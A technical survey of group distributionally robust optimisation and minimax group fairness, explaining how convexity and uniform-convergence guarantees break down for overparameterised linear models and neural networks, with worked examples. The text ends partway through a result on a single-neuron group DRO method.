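# Group-fair robust learning in overparameterised models: why convexity and uniform-convergence guarantees fail, and what can replace them

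## The objective, the guarantee and the overparameterised setting

Group-fair robust learning means training one machine learning model for a population of several groups while trying to keep its error low in every group, not just on average. The most common method is to minimise the error on the worst-off group. For small, well-behaved models, this method has a theoretical guarantee. Under conditions that users can check, low error on the worst-off group in the training data implies nearly the best achievable error on that group in new data. Large neural networks often have far more adjustable parameters than training examples, and in that case the conditions tend to fail.

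### Groups and their risks

A group can be any part of the data that someone can label in advance. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built an image dataset called Waterbirds by placing photographs of birds on new backgrounds. The model has to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the background is either water or land, which makes four groups. Waterbirds mostly appear over water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show one on land, so a model that uses only the background can score well on average and fail on those birds. In more recent work on language models, the groups are data sources (*Dynamic Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust LLM Post-Training*, 2026) or prompts binned by difficulty (*Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, 2026).

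Suppose there are $K$ groups and the data of group $i$ follow a distribution $P_i$. For a model with parameters $\theta$ and a loss function $\ell$, the group risk is the expected loss on that group's data:

$$R_i(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_i}\big[\ell(\theta;(x,y))\big].$$

Nobody can compute this number, because $P_i$ is unknown. What a developer has is $n_i$ examples from the group, and the average loss over them is the empirical group risk, $\hat R_i(\theta)$. Standard training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises the average loss over all $n$ examples together. In terms of groups, that is

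$$\min_\theta\ \sum_{i=1}^K \frac{n_i}{n}\,\hat R_i(\theta),$$

so each group counts in proportion to its size. The waterbirds on land carry about 1.2 per cent of the weight. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) drops the proportions and minimises the largest empirical group risk:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{1\le i\le K}\ \hat R_i(\theta).$$

This kind of training requires a group label for each example, but the finished model does not take the group as an input. This matters in fields such as credit and insurance, where the law forbids using protected attributes to make predictions, as Diana, Gill and colleagues (2021) point out in *Minimax Group Fairness*.

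### Why fairness and robustness share an objective

The name "distributionally robust" comes from a different concern, that the data a model is used on will differ from its training data. The general method is to choose a set of possible future distributions and minimise the worst expected loss over that set. Sagawa and colleagues use the set of all mixtures of the groups, meaning populations with the same groups in any proportions. They avoid broader sets because these can make training guard against implausible distributions.

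Write $q$ for a list of group weights, that is, non-negative numbers that sum to one, and $\Delta$ for the set of all such lists, known as the simplex. Then

$$\max_{q\in\Delta}\ \sum_{i=1}^K q_i R_i(\theta)\;=\;\max_{1\le i\le K} R_i(\theta).$$

For a fixed model, the group risks are $K$ fixed numbers, and the left-hand side is a weighted average of them. It can't exceed the largest group risk, and it equals that risk when all the weight is on the worst group. Geometrically, the sum is linear in $q$, and a linear function on a simplex (a triangle, when there are three groups) reaches its maximum at a corner. If three groups have risks of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.40, no change in their proportions can push the expected loss above 0.40. If the data within a group change, however, that group's risk can change too, and the bound of 0.40 may no longer hold.

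Fairness researchers reached the same formula, which they call minimax group fairness. It asks for the model whose largest group error is as small as possible, and Diana and colleagues credit it to earlier work by Martinez and colleagues. Diana and colleagues prefer it to the more familiar requirement that all groups have equal error. Their reason is that if some model gives every group the same error $e$, the minimax model's largest error is at most $e$, so no group does worse under the minimax model. If some group does strictly better, requiring equal error raises that group's error without lowering any other group's. *Semi-supervised Group DRO* (Awasthi, Kale and Pensia, 2024) describes minimax fairness as an instance of group DRO, and *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning* (Zhang, Zhan and colleagues, 2023) puts both under one heading with federated learning, where several data holders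 train a shared model.

The objective has a weakness that does not depend on model size. Suppose 30 per cent of one group's labels are wrong at random. No model can get that group's error below 0.30, so training can let another group's error rise from 0.05 to 0.30 without raising the maximum. Awasthi and colleagues therefore also analyse regret, which subtracts from each group's risk the lowest risk that any model in the class could reach on that group alone. Diana and colleagues address the same problem by capping every group's error at a chosen level and minimising the average error under that cap.

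### Between the average and the maximum

ERM and group DRO are two members of a larger family. Cousins (2021), in *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning*, introduced the word "malfare" for a function that combines the group risks into one number to minimise. It is the counterpart of welfare in economics, which combines utilities into one number to maximise. A separate concept is necessary because the usual axioms of welfare apply to non-negative utilities, and an unbounded loss such as squared error has no natural non-negative utility as its mirror image. The axioms lead to the power means. For group risks $s=(s_1,\dots,s_K)$ and weights $w$,

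$$M_p(s;w)=\Big(\sum_{i=1}^K w_i s_i^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p},\qquad p\ge 1.$$

The exponent $p$ in the power mean sets how much a high risk in a small group counts. At $p=1$ the power mean is the weighted average of the group risks, and as $p$ tends to infinity it approaches their maximum. If a majority with 90 per cent of the population has a risk of 0.10 and a minority with 10 per cent has a risk of 0.40, the power mean is 0.13 at $p=1$, 0.16 at $p=2$, 0.32 at $p=10$, and 0.40 in the limit.

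There is a second route from the average to the maximum, through uncertainty about the weights. Cousins (2023), in *Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning*, starts from the philosopher John Rawls's thought experiment of designing a society without knowing one's own place in it, and turns it into a game. One player fixes the risks of all groups, and an adversary then decides which group that player will belong to. Facing a free adversary, the player should minimise the largest risk. Cousins then restricts the adversary to a set $\mathcal{W}$ of permitted group weights, and the player's problem becomes

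$$\min_\theta\ \max_{w\in\mathcal{W}}\ \sum_{i=1}^K w_i R_i(\theta).$$

With the same two groups as before, the choice of $\mathcal{W}$ has this effect:

| Permitted weights $\mathcal{W}$ | What training minimises | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Only the known shares, 90% and 10% | The average (ERM, if the training data have those shares) | 0.13 |
| Minority share anywhere from 5% to 20% | The worst average within that range | 0.16 |
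| Each group keeps at least half its known share | Half the average plus half the maximum | 0.265 |
| All of $\Delta$ | The maximum (group DRO) | 0.40 |

The intermediate sets suit a model that will serve several regions with different demographics, or one region whose demographics are changing. If the real shares stay inside $\mathcal{W}$, the real average risk is at most the robust value. Cousins also shows that the best robust value and the best value under the true weights differ by at most the range of the risks times the width of $\mathcal{W}$, which is the largest total difference between two permitted lists of weights. One can combine the two routes by taking the worst power mean over $\mathcal{W}$.

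### The guarantee in two links

All of these objectives use true group risks, while training only has empirical ones. The classical guarantee connects the two. Let $\hat\theta$ be the trained model and $\theta^*$ the model in the class with the lowest true worst-group risk. Write $R_{\max}$ for the largest true group risk of a model and $\hat R_{\max}$ for its largest empirical one. The excess risk, which is the amount by which the trained model falls short of the best one, then satisfies

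$$R_{\max}(\hat\theta)-R_{\max}(\theta^*)\ \le\ \underbrace{\hat R_{\max}(\hat\theta)-\min_\theta \hat R_{\max}(\theta)}_{\text{optimisation error}}\ +\ \underbrace{\max_i\big|R_i(\hat\theta)-\hat R_i(\hat\theta)\big|+\max_i\big|R_i(\theta^*)-\hat R_i(\theta^*)\big|}_{\text{generalisation gaps}}.$$

The proof has three steps. First, the true and empirical worst-group risks of $\hat\theta$ differ by at most its largest gap in any group, because the maximum of a list changes by no more than the entry that changes most. Second, the empirical worst-group risk of $\hat\theta$ exceeds that of $\theta^*$ by at most the optimisation error, because the risk of $\theta^*$ on the training data is at least the training minimum. Third, the empirical and true worst-group risks of $\theta^*$ differ by at most its own largest gap. Suppose training stops 0.01 above the minimum, the trained model's gap is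 0.02 in the large groups and 0.15 in the smallest, and the largest gap of $\theta^*$ is 0.03. The excess risk is then at most 0.15 + 0.01 + 0.03 = 0.19, of which 0.15 comes from the smallest group.

The argument also works for objectives other than the maximum. A power mean with $p\ge1$ changes by no more than the largest change in any single risk, and so does the worst power mean over a set $\mathcal{W}$, as Cousins shows. In *To Pool or Not To Pool*, Cousins, Kumar and Venkatasubramanian (2024) write out the statistical part of the chain for any malfare function that never falls when a group's risk rises. Every version of the guarantee compares the trained model only with the best one in the class, so if the best one serves some group badly, the guarantee can hold while that group remains badly off.

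Convexity establishes the first link, because every local minimum of a convex function is a global one. A function $f$ is convex if the line segment between any two points of its graph never dips below the graph. A convex function can have many minimisers, as $\max(0,x)$ does at every $x\le 0$. A function is strictly convex if the segment lies strictly above the graph between its endpoints, and it then has at most one minimiser. For example, $x^4$ has one, while $e^{-x}$ has none because it keeps falling. A function is strongly convex if it stays convex after one subtracts some fixed upward-curving quadratic, as $x^2$ does. A strongly convex function defined everywhere has exactly one minimiser.

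Weighted sums with non-negative weights preserve convexity, and so do maxima. If every group's loss is convex in $\theta$, as in least-squares regression, the ERM and group DRO objectives are convex too, and standard methods can drive the optimisation error towards zero. The power means with $p>1$ are not strictly convex in the group risks, although Cousins lists them as such. Multiplying all the risks by a positive factor multiplies the power mean by the same factor, so its graph is straight along any ray from the origin. For finite $p>1$ and positive weights, the $p$-th power of the mean is strictly convex, and minimising it leads to the same choice of model.

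The second link needs uniform convergence. For one model fixed in advance, such as $\theta^*$, the average loss over a reasonable sample is close to the true risk by the ordinary law of averages. The trained model is different, since the training data determined which model it would be. If a thousand people each guess ten coin tosses, there is a better than even chance that someone gets all ten right, and that person's record says nothing about the next toss. The classical remedy is to require closeness for every model in the class at once: with high probability,

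$$\big|R_i(\theta)-\hat R_i(\theta)\big|\le\varepsilon_i\quad\text{for all }\theta\text{ and all groups }i.$$

Then it no longer matters how the algorithm chose. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) explain in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* that this requires the class to have finite capacity, which roughly means that it cannot fit every conceivable labelling of arbitrarily large samples. Lower capacity gives a smaller $\varepsilon_i$ for the same amount of data. One measure of the class's size is its covering number, the number of balls of a given radius needed to cover it. Without a limit on capacity, a developer risks what Cousins and colleagues call "overfitting to fairness", where a model fits a small group's training examples but does badly on that group in use.

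### More parameters than examples

A model is overparameterised when it has more adjustable parameters than there are training examples and can fit all of them exactly. The definition includes the second condition because parameter count alone is a poor guide to flexibility. Sterkenburg and colleagues recall, for example, that the curves $\sin(\alpha x)$, with the single parameter $\alpha$, form a class of infinite capacity. Interpolation means fitting every training example with zero or vanishing loss.

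A single group can have too little data even when the dataset as a whole has enough. Awasthi and colleagues construct an example with three groups and linear predictors in 20 dimensions. Two groups have plenty of data, but the third has few labelled examples, and its inputs vary on a much larger scale, so mistakes there produce larger losses. When the third group has fewer labelled examples than there are dimensions, many predictors fit those examples perfectly but do badly on the group as a whole. In their simulation, the model with the lowest empirical worst-group loss came close to the true optimum only as the third group's labelled examples approached 20. The problem is convex, so the first link holds and only the second fails.

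The best-known demonstration for neural networks is by Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They trained standard networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small images in ten classes, after replacing the training labels with random ones. A network with about 1.6 million parameters reached 100 per cent accuracy on the training set and 9.78 per cent on the test set, which is roughly chance. When trained on the true labels, the same network also fitted the training set perfectly, but its test accuracy was 85.75 per cent. Neither run used weight decay or data augmentation. They also proved that a two-layer network with $2n+d$ parameters can produce any labelling of $n$ points in $d$ dimensions.

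The gap between training and test accuracy was thus about 14 percentage points in one run and 90 in the other, with the same network and training procedure. A bound that depends only on the architecture and the number of examples must hold for both runs, so it cannot be below 90 points, which makes it useless for the run with true labels. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the experiment as evidence against bounds based on architecture alone, and leaves room for bounds that also use the norms of the weights, the data or the training algorithm. The experiment did not refute any theorem either. According to Sterkenburg and colleagues, the classical results remain true, but their conditions do not hold.

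Interpolation affects both links of the group guarantee. A model with zero loss on every training example has zero empirical risk in every group, so it is optimal for both ERM and group DRO. The optimisation error is then zero, but no group has been favoured. All the remaining risk comes from the generalisation gaps, and a bound over the whole model class is no longer informative about them. What goes wrong in each link as models grow, and what could replace convexity and uniform convergence?

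## What convexity provides, and how it is lost

When every group's risk is a convex function of the parameters, simple algorithms approach the lowest possible worst-group risk at a known rate, and every efficient compromise between the groups corresponds to some choice of group weights. If the objective is also strictly convex, each choice of weights leads to one model. The same algorithms still work for overparameterised linear models, but the weights no longer determine the model. Neural networks have this problem too, and their group risks are non-convex.

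### Solving the convex problem

Written with group weights, group DRO is the problem

$$\min_{\theta\in\Theta}\ \max_{q\in\Delta}\ \phi(\theta,q),\qquad \phi(\theta,q)=\sum_{i=1}^K q_i R_i(\theta).$$

$\phi$ is convex in $\theta$ for fixed weights, and linear, therefore concave, in $q$ for a fixed model. The problem is thus convex-concave, and one can solve it by taking small steps that lower $\phi$ in $\theta$ and raise it in $q$ at the same time.

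Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Approximation Approaches to Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond*, analyse a method that draws one example $z_{t,i}$ from every group in each round $t$. In its simplest form the updates are

$$\theta_{t+1}=\Pi_\Theta\Big(\theta_t-\eta_\theta\sum_{i=1}^K q_{t,i}\nabla\ell(\theta_t;z_{t,i})\Big),\qquad q_{t+1,i}=\frac{q_{t,i}\,e^{\eta_q\ell(\theta_t;z_{t,i})}}{\sum_{k} q_{t,k}\,e^{\eta_q\ell(\theta_t;z_{t,k})}}.$$

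Here $\eta_\theta$ and $\eta_q$ are step sizes, and $\Pi_\Theta$ moves a point to the nearest one in the permitted set $\Theta$. The model update is ordinary gradient descent, except that each group's gradient counts in proportion to its weight. The weight update multiplies each group's weight by a factor that increases with its loss, so weight shifts towards groups with higher loss. With $\eta_q=0.1$, the weight of a group with loss 1 grows by about 10 per cent in one round relative to that of a group with loss 0. After $T$ rounds the method returns $\bar\theta$, the average of the models from all rounds.

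To see why this works, let $\theta^*$ be the best model for the worst-off group. The shortfall of $\bar\theta$ then satisfies

$$\max_i R_i(\bar\theta)-\max_i R_i(\theta^*)\ \le\ \frac1T\max_{q}\sum_{t=1}^T\big[\phi(\theta_t,q)-\phi(\theta_t,q_t)\big]+\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T\big[\phi(\theta_t,q_t)-\phi(\theta^*,q_t)\big].$$

The sum over $q$ measures how much higher the total would have been with the best fixed weights in hindsight, and the other sum measures how much lower it would have been with the best fixed model. Multiplicative updates keep the sum over $q$ to order $\sqrt{T\ln K}$, and gradient descent keeps the model's sum to order $\sqrt T$. Dividing by $T$ gives a shortfall of order $\sqrt{(\ln K)/T}$.

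The argument uses convexity twice. First, the risk of an averaged model is at most the average of the models' risks, which justifies returning $\bar\theta$. Second, a convex function lies above its tangents, so the slope at $\theta_t$, the only information gradient descent uses, limits how much better $\theta^*$ can be than $\theta_t$. The proof also needs a convex and bounded $\Theta$, losses between 0 and 1, and bounded gradients. Halving the shortfall takes four times as many rounds, and the number of rounds depends on the number of groups only through its logarithm.

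Sagawa and colleagues had proved a rate of $1/\sqrt T$ for convex losses with a step that uses only one example from one group. *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond* (2022) explains that the algorithm picks the group uniformly at random and multiplies the estimates by $K$, which keeps them correct on average but makes them noisy. According to Zhang and colleagues, that algorithm needs about $K^2(\ln K)/\varepsilon^2$ examples for a shortfall of $\varepsilon$, theirs needs about $K(\ln K)/\varepsilon^2$, and any method needs at least about $K/\varepsilon^2$.

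Diana and colleagues update the weights in the same way but fully solve the weighted training problem in every round. Their method gets within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum on the training data after $(\ln K)/(2\varepsilon^2)$ rounds, or about 6,900 for four groups and $\varepsilon=0.01$. It outputs a random choice among the models from all rounds.

In Zhang and colleagues' scheme, each round uses one new example from each group, so the bound applies to the true group risks and covers the generalisation gaps too. This holds only until the smallest group runs out of new examples. With the 56 waterbirds on land, that would happen after 56 rounds, when the bound is still about $\sqrt{(\ln 4)/56} \approx 0.16$, ignoring constants. Further passes over the same data lower the empirical risks, but the bound then applies only to those risks.

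A variant lets larger groups contribute more examples to each round. The bound for a group with $n_i$ examples is of order $(1/n_{\min}+1/\sqrt{n_i})\ln K$, where $n_{\min}$ is the size of the smallest group. If the smallest group has 100 examples, the factor in brackets is 0.11 for that group and 0.02 for a group of 10,000.

Other group objectives have the same structure. Cousins shows that a power mean with $p\ge1$ is convex in $\theta$ and concave in the group weights whenever the group risks are convex in $\theta$. Zhang and colleagues study the average of the $k$ largest group risks, which limits the influence of a single outlying group. This objective comes from capping every group weight at $1/k$. For risks of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.40 and $k=2$, its value is 0.25, whereas the worst-group risk is 0.40. Recent work extends these results to new settings but still assumes convex risks. For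 example, Bai, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization over Decentralized Networks*, obtain the rate $\sqrt{(\ln K)/T}$ for workers who train without pooling their data.

### From weights to models

A model is Pareto-optimal if no other model in its class does at least as well on every group and better on at least one. Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro (2020) connect these models to weighted training in *Minimax Pareto Fairness*. Their Theorem 4.1 assumes that the class of models is convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of two of its members, and that each group's risk $R_i$ is a convex function of the model. Under these assumptions, every Pareto-optimal model minimises $\sum_i q_iR_i$ for some weights $q$.

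The reason is geometric. Each model corresponds to a point whose coordinates are its group risks. These points, together with all the points that are worse for some groups and better for none, form a convex region, because averaging two models gives risks no higher than the average of theirs. A Pareto-optimal model lies on the region's lower edge. Because the region is convex, a flat surface touches it at that point and has all of it on one side. The coefficients of that surface are the weights, and they can't be negative because the region extends upwards without limit.

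The theorem needs a small correction. Martinez and colleagues require strictly positive weights, citing a 1968 result of Geoffrion, but the best model for one group alone may need a weight of zero on all the others, as an example below shows. The geometric argument holds if zero weights are allowed.

Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025), in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, study a case where one can write the connection down. Two groups, red and blue, follow linear models with coefficients $\beta_r$ and $\beta_b$, and a single linear model has to serve both. Let $\Sigma_r$ and $\Sigma_b$ be the matrices of second moments of the two groups' inputs. With weight $\lambda$ on the red group, the best model under squared loss is

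$$\beta_\lambda=\big(\lambda\Sigma_r+(1-\lambda)\Sigma_b\big)^{-1}\big(\lambda\Sigma_r\beta_r+(1-\lambda)\Sigma_b\beta_b\big).$$

As $\lambda$ falls from 1 to 0, $\beta_\lambda$ moves from the best model for red to the best model for blue. If the model with equal errors lies between those two, $\beta_\lambda$ passes through every efficient trade-off between accuracy and equality of error. A policymaker can then express a view about fairness as a value of $\lambda$, which determines the model. However, Fallah and colleagues find that estimation from limited data can raise one group's error while lowering the other's, so the trained model may reflect different weights from the intended ones.

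The choice of weights can have a large effect in practice. Martinez and colleagues propose an algorithm that repeatedly trains on a weighted sum of the groups' risks, then shifts weight to the groups whose risk is at or above the lowest worst-group risk found so far. They have no proof that it converges, but they tested it with a neural network that predicts from clinical notes whether intensive-care patients will die, using eight groups defined by age, ethnicity and outcome. Standard training had an accuracy of 89.5 per cent on average and 19.0 per cent in the worst group. Sampling all groups equally raised worst-group accuracy to 66.8 per cent. The algorithm's weights raised it to 72.6 per cent, with an average accuracy of 76.2 per cent.

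The theorem gives weights for any efficient outcome. Going the other way, from weights to a single model, requires strict convexity in $\theta$, since a strictly convex objective has at most one minimiser. The formula for $\beta_\lambda$ has the same requirement, because the matrix in the first bracket must be invertible. Strong convexity would also add stability, so replacing one example would move the minimiser only slightly.

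An objective that is strictly convex in the group risks can still be minimised by many different models. For finite $p>1$ and positive weights, the $p$-th power of a power mean is strictly convex in the group risks. Minimising a power mean therefore determines a single list of group risks when the region described above is convex, but different models can have those same risks.

### Flat directions in linear models

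Consider a linear model with $d$ parameters, which predicts $\theta\cdot x$ for an input $x$, and a loss that is strictly convex in the prediction, such as squared loss. Let example $j$ carry the weight $w_j$, which is its group's weight divided by the number of examples in the group. The curvature of the training objective is given by its Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives:

$$H(\theta)=\sum_{j=1}^n w_j\,\ell''(\theta\cdot x_j,y_j)\;x_jx_j^\top.$$

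Each matrix $x_jx_j^\top$ has rank one, since it maps any vector $v$ to a multiple of $x_j$. A sum of $n$ such matrices has rank at most $n$. If $d$ exceeds $n$, the objective has no curvature in at least $d-n$ independent directions.

The objective is flat in those directions. Adding any multiple of a vector $v$ at right angles to every training input to the parameters $\theta$ leaves the training predictions unchanged, because $(\theta+cv)\cdot x_j=\theta\cdot x_j$ for every number $c$. Every group's empirical risk therefore stays the same, and so does any malfare function of those risks. The flat directions depend only on the inputs, so no choice of group weights can remove them. But on a new input that is not at right angles to $v$, the prediction changes with $c$ and can take any value. Martinez and colleagues represent clinical notes as 10,000 word statistics in their model. A linear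 model on those features, trained on 1,000 patients, would have at least 9,000 flat directions.

The objective is still convex, so gradient descent still drives the training loss towards its infimum. With logistic loss there may be no minimiser, because a model that classifies every example correctly can always lower its loss further by scaling up its parameters.

A two-person dataset shows what becomes of the group weights. The loss is $\tfrac12(\theta\cdot x-y)^2$, and each group has one example. In the version with one parameter, both examples have the input $x=1$, but group A has the label $y=1$ and group B has $y=-1$. With weight $q$ on group A, training minimises

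$$\tfrac q2(\theta-1)^2+\tfrac{1-q}2(\theta+1)^2 .$$

Setting the derivative $\theta+1-2q$ to zero gives $\theta=2q-1$. Group A then has a loss of $2(1-q)^2$ and group B a loss of $2q^2$.

| Weight $q$ on A | $\theta$ | Loss of A | Loss of B | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.02 | 1.62 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | −0.8 | 1.62 | 0.02 | 0.18 |

Each weight $q$ gives a different model, and the worst-off group's loss is lowest at $q=\tfrac12$. The model $\theta=1$ is Pareto-optimal because it is the only one with zero loss on A, but it requires $q=1$, which puts zero weight on B. Martinez and colleagues' theorem excludes this case.

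In a three-parameter version of this example, group A has the input $(1,0,0)$ and group B the input $(1,1,0)$, with the same labels as before. Fitting A requires $\theta_1=1$. Fitting B requires $\theta_1+\theta_2=-1$, so $\theta_2=-2$. Every model of the form $\theta=(1,-2,c)$ therefore gives both groups zero loss, whatever $q$ is. The curve of efficient trade-offs shrinks to a single point at zero. The multiplicative updates then leave the weights unchanged, because they multiply each one by $e^0=1$. The value of $c$ depends on the training algorithm's implicit regularisation. A penalty on the size of $\theta$ would make the solution depend on $q$ again.

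The trade-off has disappeared only from the training data. Suppose the second coordinate was peculiar to the one person sampled from group B, and new members of B have the input $(1,0,0)$, like members of A. The three-parameter model then predicts 1 for them, and their loss is 2. The one-parameter model with $q=\tfrac12$ would have given them a loss of 0.5. The three-parameter model's predictions for them do not depend on $c$, but its prediction for someone with the input $(1,1,1)$ is $-1+c$, and the training data do not determine $c$.

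Another result of Martinez and colleagues explains why this happens so easily. With unlimited data and no restriction on the class of models, the best classifier for weights $q$ under two standard losses is

$$h_q(x)=\frac{\sum_i q_i\,p_i(x)\,p_i(y\mid x)}{\sum_i q_i\,p_i(x)},$$

where $p_i(x)$ is the density of input $x$ in group $i$ and $p_i(y\mid x)$ lists the probabilities of the labels there. The classifier is an average of what would be best for each group, and the weights affect it only where the groups share inputs and disagree about the labels. At an input that occurs in one group alone, $q_i$ cancels. If no input occurs twice in a training set, every input in it belongs to one group alone. A model flexible enough to treat each training input separately therefore finds no conflict between the groups, even if the populations overlap completely.

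### Neural networks near a perfect fit

The training loss of a neural network is not convex as a whole, even with few parameters. With few parameters it may still be convex near a minimum, but *Loss landscapes and optimization in over-parameterized non-linear systems and neural networks* (Liu, Zhu and Belkin, 2020) shows that overparameterisation generally removes this local convexity too.

They treat fitting the data as solving $n$ equations in $d$ unknowns. If $d$ is larger than $n$, the solutions usually form a surface of dimension $d-n$, which is usually curved because the network is non-linear in its parameters. The minimisers of a convex function form a convex set, which contains the straight segment between any two of its points. A curved surface doesn't contain all of these segments, so the loss can't be convex in any neighbourhood of a minimum on it. With fewer parameters than examples,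 minima are typically isolated points, and the loss curves upwards in every direction around them.

The smallest example is a network that multiplies its input by $\theta_1$ and then by $\theta_2$. With one training example, $x=1$ and $y=1$, the loss is $\tfrac12(\theta_1\theta_2-1)^2$, and the perfect fits form the curve $\theta_1\theta_2=1$. Both $(2,\tfrac12)$ and $(\tfrac12,2)$ have zero loss, but the point halfway between them, $(1.25,1.25)$, has a loss of about 0.16. The loss halfway between two different perfect fits is positive however close together they are. At $(1,1)$ the Hessian has no negative eigenvalue, but at $(1.1,1.1)$ it has an eigenvalue of $-0.21$. For the general case, Liu and colleagues prove that the loss is non-convex near a perfect fit if the predictions respond to the parameters at that point and, for at least one example, the matrix of second derivatives of the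 prediction has rank above $2n$.

Gradient descent nevertheless fits large networks to their training data without much trouble. Liu and colleagues explain this with a condition called PL*, after the mathematicians Polyak and Łojasiewicz. A non-negative loss $L$ satisfies it on a region if, for some $\mu>0$,

$$\tfrac12\|\nabla L(\theta)\|^2\ \ge\ \mu\,L(\theta)$$

everywhere in that region. The gradient can then vanish only where the loss is zero, which rules out getting stuck at a poor fit. If the step size $\eta$ is small enough for the smoothness of $L$, a gradient step lowers the loss by at least $\tfrac\eta2\|\nabla L\|^2$, and therefore

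$$L(\theta_{t+1})\le(1-\eta\mu)\,L(\theta_t).$$

With $\eta\mu=0.01$, about 460 steps reduce the loss by a factor of 100. A method whose error falls as $1/\sqrt T$ must multiply its number of rounds by 10,000 to get the same reduction. The original PL condition compares the gradient with the gap between the current loss and the lowest possible loss, and one can't compute that gap from a single point. *Fit without fear* (2021) suggests this as one reason optimisation researchers had not used the condition more. When a perfect fit exists, the lowest loss is zero, so the gap is the current loss.

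For squared loss, $\mu$ can be the smallest eigenvalue of the tangent kernel, an $n\times n$ matrix whose entry for two examples is the inner product of the gradients of their predictions with respect to the parameters. In a linear model, this is the inner product of the two inputs. The three-parameter example above has the kernel $\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}$, whose smallest eigenvalue is about 0.38. In the one-parameter version, all four entries are 1 and the smallest eigenvalue is 0. When $d>n$, the $d\times d$ Hessian of a linear model can't have full rank, so minimisers are not unique. But the $n\times n$ kernel usually does have full rank, so gradient descent converges fast.

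In the product example, the kernel is the single number $\theta_1^2+\theta_2^2$, so PL* holds in any region bounded away from the origin. It fails at the origin because the gradient there is zero while the loss is $\tfrac12$. Liu and colleagues expect that, in general, PL* holds over most of the parameter space but not all of it.

Liu and colleagues prove this for networks that are wide enough, within a ball around a random starting point, and show that gradient descent then finds a perfect fit inside that ball. The required width grows in proportion to the number of examples and to the radius raised to the power $6L+2$, where $L$ is the number of hidden layers. With two hidden layers, doubling the radius multiplies the required width by 16,384. The proof assumes a smooth activation function, which excludes the common ReLU, $\sigma(t)=\max\{0,t\}$, although they believe the result extends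 to it.

The theorem covers a single sum of squared losses, not the maximum over groups. Fixed positive weights have a limited effect, since they reduce $\mu$ at most in proportion to the smallest weight on any example. In group DRO, however, the weights change during training, and the weight of a group with low loss can approach zero, so the theorem does not apply directly. This limitation matters little, because if plain gradient descent on the average loss reaches a perfect fit, that fit is optimal for every group objective at once.

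### Convexity in function space

Although neural networks are not convex in their parameters, Martinez and colleagues argue that their theorem still applies because it needs convexity only in the space of functions. Networks can approximate any reasonable function, so for any two networks there is a third whose outputs are close to the average of theirs. Cross-entropy and the Brier score, a squared error on predicted probabilities, are convex in the outputs.

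A class that contains networks of every size is convex, but the class of networks with a fixed architecture need not be. A single ReLU neuron can compute $\max\{0,x\}$ or $\max\{0,-x\}$, but their average, $|x|/2$, takes two neurons. In general, the average of two networks of width $m$ is a network of width $2m$. A large network may come close to an average without the extra width, so the theorem may hold approximately, with an error that depends on the architecture.

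Convexity in function space also has little bearing on training, because gradient descent updates parameters. The functions computed by $\theta_1\theta_2x$ are all the lines through the origin, which form a convex class. Squared loss is convex in the slope but not in $(\theta_1,\theta_2)$. Conversely, linear logistic regression is not a convex class, as Martinez and colleagues note, because the average of two sigmoid curves is not a sigmoid curve. Its cross-entropy loss is still convex in the parameters, which is enough for both the training algorithm and the geometric argument behind Theorem 4.1.

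The reply is weakest on uniqueness. If we knew the true distributions, strict convexity in the outputs would determine the best function wherever the weighted groups have data, as the formula for $h_q$ does. But the empirical risks depend only on a function's values at the $n$ training inputs, so strict convexity determines only the predictions there. Two functions that agree on those inputs have identical empirical risks in every group, however much they differ elsewhere, as the models $(1,-2,c)$ do.

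### Duality and the single neuron

In a convex-concave problem the order of minimising and maximising does not matter. By a theorem of Sion, which Cousins applies to these objectives,

$$\min_\theta\max_q\phi(\theta,q)=\max_q\min_\theta\phi(\theta,q)$$

when the set of achievable risks is convex and so is the set of weights, which must also be closed. One can then look for the least favourable weights and train on them. In the one-parameter example, training with weight $q$ gives a weighted loss of $2q(1-q)$. This is largest at $q=\tfrac12$, where it equals $\tfrac12$, exactly the lowest worst-group loss.

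Without convexity the left-hand side can be larger. Suppose there are only three models, with group risks of $(0,1)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0.6,0.6)$. The third has the lowest worst-group risk, 0.6. With weight $q$ on the first group and $1-q$ on the second, the weighted risks are $1-q$, $q$ and 0.6. One of the first two is always at most 0.5, so no choice of $q$ makes the third model the minimiser. An algorithm that alternates between training and reweighting will switch back and forth between the first two models, each of which fails one group completely. Martinez and colleagues acknowledge that weighted sums may miss the minimax model when convexity fails.

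Randomisation closes the gap. Using each of the two extreme models half the time gives both groups an expected risk of 0.5, which is better than 0.6. This is why Diana and colleagues do not need the model class to be convex. They need a procedure that solves every weighted training problem exactly. They have one for problems such as least-squares regression, but for classification error they rely on heuristics, so their theorem no longer covers the result. A network that can fit all the data also closes the gap, but only on the training set, where both sides of the equation are zero.

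Many algorithms for minimax problems with a non-convex model guarantee only that they approach a stationary point, where small changes bring no improvement to first order. A stationary point can be a poor model, as the origin is in the product example. Stronger results exist for very small models. *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers a single neuron, which predicts $\sigma(w\cdot x)$ for a known activation function $\sigma$ such as ReLU. The labels may contain arbitrary errors, and the aim is a low squared loss on the worst-off group, with an optional penalty for unequal group weights.

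Let $w_*$ be the best neuron for this objective and OPT its loss on its worst group. Cao and colleagues' algorithm finds, with high probability, a $\hat w$ with

$$\|\hat w-w_*\|^2\le C\cdot\mathrm{OPT}+\varepsilon$$

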